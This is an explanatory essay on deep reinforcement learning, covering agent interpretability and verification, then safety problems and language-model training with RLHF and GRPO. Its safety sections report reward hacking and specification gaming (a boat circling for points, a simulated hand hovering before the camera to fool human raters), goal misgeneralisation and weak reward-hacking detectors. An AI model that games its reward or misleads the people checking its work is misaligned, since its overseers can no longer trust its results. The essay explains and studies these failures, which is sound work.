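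Approximate methods follow ranges of values through the network. If *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x + 8y lies between 0 and 10, and the next layer can work with that range. This is fast, and anything it proves is true, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, if a network subtracts a quantity between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but the simplest version of this method gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two quantities as unrelated.

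Agents are harder to verify because they use their networks repeatedly. Verifying ten steps of a policy with 30 ReLU units can involve 300 units, along with a description of how the environment responds to each action. If the environment is random, the proof must also account for probabilities.

For five game situations in Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the seven inputs could change before the agent would choose a different action. The calculation took less than three seconds per situation for a decision tree. For a network, a specialised program called Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. DQN has 28,224 inputs (four frames of 84 × 84 pixels) rather than seven.

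In the simplified Pong game, they proved that the repaired tree never loses. They showed that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies to the next 40 steps, and so on. The computer check took under five seconds but required exact equations for the ball and paddle. Nobody had such equations for Atari Pong, so there they could only check how sensitive the tree was to small changes. For cart-pole, they approximated the physics with simpler equations and proved that the pole would stay up for the first ten steps.

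A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. A proof that an agent's action stays the same when its inputs change slightly is useful, but that action may still be a bad one.

### Features inside a CoinRun agent

Replacing a network with a tree doesn't show what the network itself has learned. Hilton and colleagues tried to find this out for their CoinRun agent. They recorded the activity of one middle layer while the agent played, and used a standard statistical method to group the layer's outputs into a few recurring patterns. Several patterns corresponded to objects in the game, including coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then estimated how much each pattern raised or lowered the agent's value estimate, which in this game is roughly its predicted probability of finishing the level.

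This let them trace specific mistakes. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent had no memory, so it jumped as if the buzzsaw wasn't there and couldn't avoid it when it reappeared.

Unlike most of the saliency claims that Atrey and colleagues collected, these interpretations were tested directly. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights by hand to remove the buzzsaw feature and ran the edited agent on 10,000 levels. Its losses to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The feature mattered, but it wasn't the agent's only way of detecting buzzsaws, since the original agent lost 32% of levels to them when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible.

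They could find readable features only if the agent had trained on many levels. They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged what share of the features made sense. The table gives averages calculated from their figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
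| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

In agents that memorised 100 levels, features often responded to irrelevant background objects, while agents trained on many more levels had to recognise objects wherever they appeared. Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form if and only if the training data are varied enough.

The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive but weak. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, networks are hard to interpret partly because their training is narrow, not only because they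 are deep. It would also mean that agents with narrow training, which are the most likely to fail in new settings, are the hardest to inspect.

Detailed studies like this one usually examine a single agent. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* analyses a similar network in a maze game with coloured keys. According to the paper, the most important next step is to repeat the findings in other environments and networks.

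### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether it had nevertheless learned ideas that chess players would recognise. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

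They used probes, which are small models that try to predict a concept from a network's internal activity. For a concept that someone can measure with a number, such as how freely the pieces can move, a linear probe has the form

concept ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the h's are the outputs of one layer of the network. The team fits the weights on many positions and tests the probe on others. Chess suits this method because older chess programs contain formulas for dozens of concepts, so a computer can label any number of positions automatically.

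A probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to calculate from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted probes to the network's raw input as well. Probes on the inner layers predicted many concepts better than probes on the input did, so the network had computed something relevant to those concepts. The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many points in training, which also showed them when each concept appeared. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run followed almost the same course.

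McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show correlation, not causation. A network might compute how safe the king is and never use the result. The predictions were also incomplete, so AlphaZero's version of a concept differs somewhat from the human one. AlphaZero normally searches through continuations before picking a move, so even a perfect account of its network would explain only part of its play.

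Probes of this kind can find only concepts that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that people lack. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that were uncommon in human games, and kept those they could teach to another program. They turned each pattern into a set of chess puzzles and had four top grandmasters study them, to test whether humans could understand and apply the new ideas.

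### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents that do well usually use a model of the game to look ahead. But in 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, an agent that played very well without such a model. It also improved when it had extra time to compute before moving. It appeared to be planning, though it might just have learned good rules of thumb.

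In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) try to decide between these explanations. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does.

They guessed that the agent keeps two pieces of information for each square of the board: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and fitted linear probes to predict, from the network's activity, what the agent would later do on each square. The network's layers have the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, so each probe could use only the 32 numbers for its own square.

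Bush and colleagues scored the probes with a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight. Simple accuracy would have been misleading because the agent never touches most squares. If the right answer is "never" for 90% of squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate. On the equal-weight measure, the probes did far better than ones given only the board.

When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes a piece was missing. They could also watch the paths change as the agent computed. In one example, the agent started planning an obvious route for a box, abandoned that route because it was blocked, and built a longer one. The agent extended paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and worked on several at once. During training, these plans appeared at about the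 same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

The AlphaZero study couldn't show that the network used the concepts its probes detected. Bush and colleagues tested whether their agent used its plan by changing the activity that represented it. They could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, since it shows that the plan affects what the agent does.

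Sokoban is an unusually good place to look for plans. The board is fully visible, nothing happens by chance, and the network's layout matches the board square by square. The researchers also had to guess which concepts to look for. A robot that works from camera images has no obvious equivalent of "the direction in which the box will leave this square", and a failed search wouldn't prove that the robot had no plan.

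### How researchers check an explanation

According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers evaluate explanations in three main ways. They ask people whether an explanation helped them, measure how faithful it is to the agent, or test whether they can use it to improve the agent.

A method called StateMask illustrates the second and third. It trains an extra network to find the steps at which the agent can act at random without much effect on the final reward, and it treats the remaining steps as critical. Suppose that random actions at ten supposedly critical steps cut an agent's average return from 100 to 40, while random actions at ten other steps cut it only to 90. The method has then found steps that matter, but it hasn't shown why they matter. Some of the drop may also come from pushing the agent into unfamiliar situations. Blurring part of a screen has the same problem, because it produces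 images that the game would never show.

Researchers have also used this kind of explanation to repair agents. In one simulated game, an agent had to run past an opponent, who could win by pretending to fall over. An explanation method identified the moments when this misled the agent, and the agent won considerably more often when the opponent was hidden from it at those moments. An attacker can use the same information, and disturbing an agent at just 10% of its steps can greatly reduce its reward.

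User studies are the weakest of these checks, because people can find an explanation clear and convincing even if it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues want future systems to describe an agent's strategy in ordinary language so that non-experts can follow it. Such descriptions would be easier to read than heat maps, but like the reasoning that language models write out, they would need at least as much checking.

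### Is it enough to test the agent?

Explanations are hard to produce and often wrong, so one alternative is to test the agent thoroughly instead. Users care about what the agent does, and a test measures that directly. If an agent completes 10,000 randomly chosen levels without failing, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such levels. Saliency maps and probes don't provide a comparable guarantee. Testing also exposed the CoinRun agents that had memorised their training levels, without anyone looking inside them. They completed more than 99.9% of their training levels but only 63% of new ones.

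That test worked because the researchers already suspected memorisation and could generate new levels. The 0.03% applies only to levels from the same source as the tests. The agents that relied on hint pixels would keep passing tests as long as the hints were on the screen, and a tester would have to think of removing them. A saliency map makes it obvious to try that. KataGo also had an excellent record until researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

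An agent can also score highly and still have a problem that the reward doesn't measure. One of the cart-pole networks that Bastani and colleagues trained got a perfect reward but was not stable in the engineering sense, which requires the system to eventually settle at its target position. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. The team found the instability by analysing the controller, and had to train a different one to get stability.

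Testing is probably enough when the test conditions closely match the conditions of use and an occasional failure is acceptable, as in most video games. Neither is likely to be true for a robot working near people. In that case, even an unreliable explanation can be useful if it leads someone to run a test that nobody had thought of.

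## How did deep reinforcement learning raise safety concerns?

An agent can earn a high reward without doing what its designer wanted, and researchers saw this well before they used deep networks. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a version of SARSA, without a deep network, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because a reward only at the goal would have been very sparse, they also rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point.

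Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They had rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but had not punished it for driving away, so it drove in circles, collecting rewards on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards along the way to a goal. In Klassen's small example, an agent moves along a row of four positions. Each step costs 1, and the last step, which reaches the goal, earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

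Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ and adds this amount to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3. The shaping rewards cancel out over a round trip, so the trip's total reward is −2, as it was without shaping. In general, this kind of shaping changes the best achievable Q(s, a) by exactly −Φ(s). This amount is the same for every action in a state, so the best action under the original reward doesn't change. The theorem doesn't ensure that the original reward was right.

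### Five problems with a cleaning robot

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned scattered worries about such behaviour into a research agenda. They described five ways in which a learning system could cause accidents, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

| Problem | Example |
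|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check every decision about what to throw away |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

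All of these problems can arise without a deep network. A robot with a table of values could learn to cover up messes if the table included that action. But designers can often foresee every option in a small problem, and they can't in the complicated environments where deep networks made reinforcement learning possible.

### Reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

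The boat and, 18 years earlier, the bicycle both went in circles because the agent could repeatedly collect a reward for partial progress. DQN-style learning from the screen didn't create this loophole, though a powerful learner may be more likely to find one.

According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a reward is misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what its designer wants, and reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting the mismatch. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title phrase as a slightly broader term for any behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom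 face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm worked correctly in such cases. It found an easy way to maximise the quantity it was given. A worse algorithm might have missed it and ended up closer to the intended behaviour.

A made-up traffic example shows how this can happen. Nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth, controlled by an agent, is waiting to join. Each car has 10 km to travel. The designer wants short journey times but rewards a high average speed.

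| What the tenth car does | Average speed | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges abruptly, slowing everyone to 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 15 minutes |
| Merges smoothly, with everyone at 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 12 minutes |
| Stays on the ramp while the others drive at 60 km/h | 54 km/h | 21 minutes if it waits two hours, and rising |

An agent that improves from the first policy to the second gets a higher reward and shortens the journeys. If it then finds the third, its reward rises again, but the tenth car never arrives. A designer who had seen only the first two policies would have had good reason to trust the reward.

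### Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this on four simulated tasks: a realistic version of the traffic problem, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained agents on each flawed reward, then scored the agents on the true one.

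They mainly measured capability by network size, which they increased by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
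| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

In the merging task, small networks learned to let cars join the motorway, which slightly delayed the traffic. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the cars on the ramp instead. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition. A developer who tested a small network and then trained a larger one could find that the larger one behaves badly in a way the test didn't reveal. The change occurred between separately trained agents of different sizes, so it doesn't show that a single agent would suddenly change after deployment.

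The team also varied other kinds of capability. When a traffic agent could control acceleration more precisely, its flawed reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, the agent trained on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Longer training first raised the true reward and later lowered it, even though larger networks had caused no such problem. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

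Two of the five harmful cases depend on a debatable choice of "true" reward. Larger COVID agents imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly because the true reward included a political cost for restrictions without visible signs of infection. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Whether a patient prefers the safer treatment or the cheaper one may depend on whether they can afford the insulin.

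The penalty for shooting in Riverraid turned out to be harmless. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points even though they shot less. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. The study shows that capability can turn a small flaw into a serious one. The researchers chose the nine flaws themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often this happens.

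Reward hacking can occur even when the flawed reward usually agrees with the true one. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between the two in most of the cases they examined, including some where reward hacking occurred. They tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 89% of the time on one traffic task but only 45% of the time on the COVID task, which is worse than guessing. Each detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task.

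Another response is to limit how hard the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals of this kind, including Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with a trusted policy, ranks the possible actions by reward, and picks at random from, say, the top 10% of that policy's distribution. Suppose the trusted policy would take a disastrous action once in 1,000 choices. Even if that action ranks first under the flawed reward, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100 choices, while a perfect maximiser would take it every time. The drawbacks are that the quantilizer also rarely picks an unusually good action, and that somebody has to supply the trusted policy.

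### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, as the agent received 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. But in training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same rewards, so the agent couldn't learn from the data which of the two mattered.

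The same ambiguity can arise without a deep network. Suppose a linear agent estimates the value of a position from two features:

V(s) ≈ w₁ × distance to coin + w₂ × distance to end

In training, the coin and the end of the level are always equally far from the agent, so if each step from the coin lowers the true value by 1, any weights on the two distances that add up to −1 give the correct value. But if the coin is three steps to the left and the end is five steps to the right, an agent with a weight of −1 on the distance to the coin and 0 on the distance to the end goes left, while an agent with those weights swapped goes right. More training on the original levels would not distinguish between the two pairs of weights.

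Deep networks generalise well enough to run and jump through unfamiliar levels, so they can pursue the wrong goal competently. A lookup table would avoid this only because it can't generalise to new levels at all. It is also hard to predict how deep networks will choose between ambiguous goals. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that give more frequent feedback.

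Comparing the rewards helps to distinguish three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Reward the agent gets | Its skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | It uses them to exploit the reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Low in the new setting | It uses them for another goal |
| Loss of capability | Low in the new setting | They no longer work |

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for the last two. They calculate how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal, and how probable it is under policies with no goal. In a simple grid, they constructed paths to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that these were goal-directed. Mostly wandering paths got about 7%. The calculation is impractical in complicated environments, so for CoinRun they had to judge the agent's goal from its behaviour.

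In other experiments, agents learned different wrong goals. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, a mouse kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Agents trained to reach a yellow line were tested with a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This wasn't obviously wrong, since the training never specified whether the colour or the shape mattered. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. After training with few keys, it was tested with plenty, and went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

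The policy and the critic, which estimates value, can even learn different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, because the policy had learned to move right.

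A success rate alone may not show whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal, because the agent can reach that goal by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) tested agents in the game of the same name after moving the coin. A standard agent got the coin on 59% of levels, but an agent that could not see the coin still got it on 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path.

More varied training can solve the problem, but the designer has to notice which things always occur together in training in order to separate them. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation and continued to rely on location until the cheese had appeared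 over quite a large area.

### Learning without dangerous mistakes

A reinforcement learning agent normally learns to avoid a mistake by making it. This is harmless in a video game, but Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby point out in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an energy control system can't be allowed to cut off a hospital's electricity to learn that it shouldn't. Safe exploration is the problem of learning enough about the environment without causing such harm. Javier García and Fernando Fernández's 2015 survey divides the methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that restrict or guide its exploration.

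The most common formulation of the first kind is the constrained Markov decision process. In addition to the reward, the environment returns a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and the agent has to solve

maximise E[return], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where *d* is the limit. The Lagrangian method turns this into an ordinary reward problem by adding a price λ for exceeding the limit:

L(π, λ) = E[return] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

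Suppose the limit is 25. Policy A has a return of 100 and a cost of 40, and policy B has a return of 80 and a cost of 20. With λ = 0.5, L is 92.5 for A and 82.5 for B, so maximising L selects A, which breaks the limit. With λ = 2, L is 70 for A and 90 for B, so it selects B. Nobody has to set λ by hand, because the program raises it while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below 0, while the cost is under the limit. As λ changes, the program also adjusts the policy to increase L.

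Even a policy that meets the constraint exactly may be dangerous. If 99 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the last has a cost of 2,500, the average cost is 25. A designer who cares about the worst case needs a different constraint. The method also doesn't protect against hazards that the cost function leaves out, so a mistake in specifying the cost can be as harmful as one in the reward.

The limit need not hold during training, either. The program raises λ only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and the agent learns which actions are costly by taking them. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei examined this in 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots have to reach goals without touching hazards. Ordinary PPO and TRPO earned high returns by ignoring the costs. The Lagrangian versions earned lower returns and brought the average cost close to the limit by the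 end of training, but violated the limit earlier in training. Constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to stay near the limit after every update, mostly failed to meet it because its theoretical guarantee depends on approximations that were not accurate enough. The results of comparisons between these methods can also change easily, as the effect of PPO's clipping range in CRAX showed.

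A person can instead block dangerous actions before they happen. William Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2018 with Atari agents. A human watched for about four hours and blocked each action that would have led to a catastrophe. A network then learned to imitate these interventions and took over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the network prevented all of them. In a harder game it only made them less frequent, because the agent found situations that the network misjudged. The researchers estimated that more complicated environments would require an impractical amount of human labour.

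### Learning the reward from people

People can often recognise a good result even if they can't write a formula for it. Christiano and colleagues used this in 2017 to replace the hand-written reward with a learned one. Their program repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program selects pairs of short clips, one or two seconds long, of its behaviour.
2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to judge.
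3. A neural network learns to predict a reward that agrees with these choices, and the agent trains on the predicted reward.

The network adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Totals of 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second give a 73% probability that the person will choose the first. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the first clip's total and raises the second's.

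With about 700 comparisons, agents on many simulated robot tasks came close to the results of agents trained on the true reward. Atari agents received 5,500 comparisons and had more mixed results. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. That task had no existing reward, and writing one by hand would have been difficult.

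Agents can still hack learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons before training the agent, with none added later. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Pan and colleagues report that Borja Ibarz and colleagues later found the same problem in three other Atari games. When the reward network stopped learning, the agent eventually had a high predicted score but a low real one.

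Using a deep network to learn the reward adds a source of failure. A hand-written reward has whatever flaws its designer put in, but a learned reward can also be wrong in situations its training data didn't cover, and training pushes the agent towards situations where the predicted reward is too high. OpenAI had warned in its post on the boat race that a reward network might assign high rewards to situations that matched no sensible goal.

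Asking people for new comparisons as the agent improves corrects many of these errors, as long as they can see what the agent is doing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case from the same 2017 work in which people couldn't. A simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. Language models' answers can be even harder for people to check.

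### Oversight and society

Whittlestone and colleagues assume that deep reinforcement learning will spread from games into infrastructure, online services and robotics. Human oversight usually means that a person can review a decision before it takes effect, as a doctor can with a suggested diagnosis. An agent that adjusts a building's energy use may make hundreds of small decisions in a short time, too many to review even afterwards. Engineers can have it switch off and alert someone when a reading crosses a threshold, but Whittlestone and colleagues question whether this is enough. If the agent also keeps learning after deployment, it may no longer behave as it did when people approved it.

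Most of these concerns would apply equally to a fast controller built from tables or linear rules. Deep networks make them worse because people can't easily tell what the controller has learned, and because networks extend automation to tasks older methods couldn't handle.

Even a reward that produces exactly the behavior a company wants may harm other people. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a system that selects social media posts to get as many clicks as possible. It can do this by finding posts that people like or by showing them divisive material. The researchers repeat Stuart Russell's suggestion that such systems have changed users' preferences to make them more predictable and more extreme, but offer no measurements to support it. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which an employer pays for something measurable and the employee neglects everything else.

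Technical progress may solve one problem and worsen another. An agent that needs less data gives companies less reason to collect it through surveillance, but is easier for small groups to misuse. Better simulators reduce dangerous practice in the real world, but may let a company develop a system in private, with less public warning before its release. Whittlestone and colleagues therefore consider uneven progress a warning sign, for example if agents become good enough to manage a water supply before anyone can secure them against attack. They also argue that automation forecasts may have underestimated the risk to manual jobs because forecasters assumed robots would remain clumsy.

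### Are these only toy cases?

Sceptics can point out that the boat going round in circles hurt nobody, and Whittlestone and colleagues call the case "more amusing than concerning". The bicycle, the boat and the Lego block all misbehaved in simulation or in research, where people noticed and could change the reward. In many of the more systematic studies, researchers set up the failures on purpose. Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed rewards, and Langosco and colleagues always put the coin in the same place. A list of 60 examples is little help in judging how often such failures happen without the number of experiments that went well. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that EleutherAI, a research group, found it harder than expected to get language models to learn reward hacking.

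This is a strong argument against treating the examples as evidence that disaster is likely, but a weaker reason to expect that testing will catch the problem. Some failures arose in ordinary, unaltered benchmarks. Pan and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which agents playing Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist got stuck in loops that earned a small reward each time. The researchers who found the boat's loop could also see at once that it wasn't racing. It is much harder to notice that a traffic controller has raised the average speed by keeping a few cars waiting, particularly if the city measures only speed.

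Another objection is that agents exploiting bugs in a simulator tell us little about the real world, which has no such bugs. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They reply that the real fault was a false assumption about what the robot could do, and that designers make false assumptions about real environments too. A traffic system's designer might assume that the software controlling the roads has no security flaws. So the same kind of failure is possible outside a simulator, although the simulated robot isn't an example of one.

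Real robots provide some evidence for the sceptics. Companies now sell walking robots trained by reinforcement learning, which would be difficult if reward hacking were unmanageable. Their engineers typically combine several reward terms, such as speed, balance and energy use, and adjust the weights when a robot moves strangely. This works because people can recognise good walking when they see it. Choosing the weights remains difficult, and the same trial and error would be unacceptable for a system whose first serious mistake could injure someone.

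## Do the same difficulties appear when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It gives every possible token a probability, so it already has the form of a policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines the rest of the Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward normally comes only at the end and the discount factor is 1, so every token in an answer has the same return.

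This set-up removes some familiar difficulties. The state contains the whole history, and the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. The agent also starts with a lot of knowledge. A policy that picked at random among tens of thousands of tokens would practically never write a correct proof and get a reward. A model already trained to predict trillions of tokens of text may solve the same problem once in ten tries.

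Wang and colleagues show that this earlier training, called pretraining, and reinforcement learning share the same basic update:

Δθ ∝ c × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

In pretraining, *c* is 1 for every token, so the model learns to imitate the text whatever its quality. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and *c* depends on the reward, so it can be negative for the tokens of a bad answer.

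### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. It has three stages:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of the result as a reference model.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine, and people rank them. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer in each pair higher, as in the earlier work with clips of robots and games.
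3. PPO trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The last stage includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

reward − β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

Suppose an answer scores 2, and training has made it 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. The penalty is much larger for an answer that had almost no probability under the reference model but has become likely through training. This makes the trained model less likely to write strange text that happens to get a high score.

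### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train models that reason at length before answering. The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. Each training step went as follows:

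1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. A program rewarded answers that were correct, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code on test cases. It gave another reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer between the right markers.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
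4. An update made the better answers more probable, using PPO's clipped ratio and a small penalty for moving away from a reference model.

The comparison in the third step gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight work out like this:

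| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If the eight answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

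PPO would use a critic to supply the baseline. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this is difficult for long proofs, because the critic would have to predict partway through whether the proof will work, and it learns the outcome only when the proof is complete. GRPO needs no critic because it uses the other answers as the baseline.

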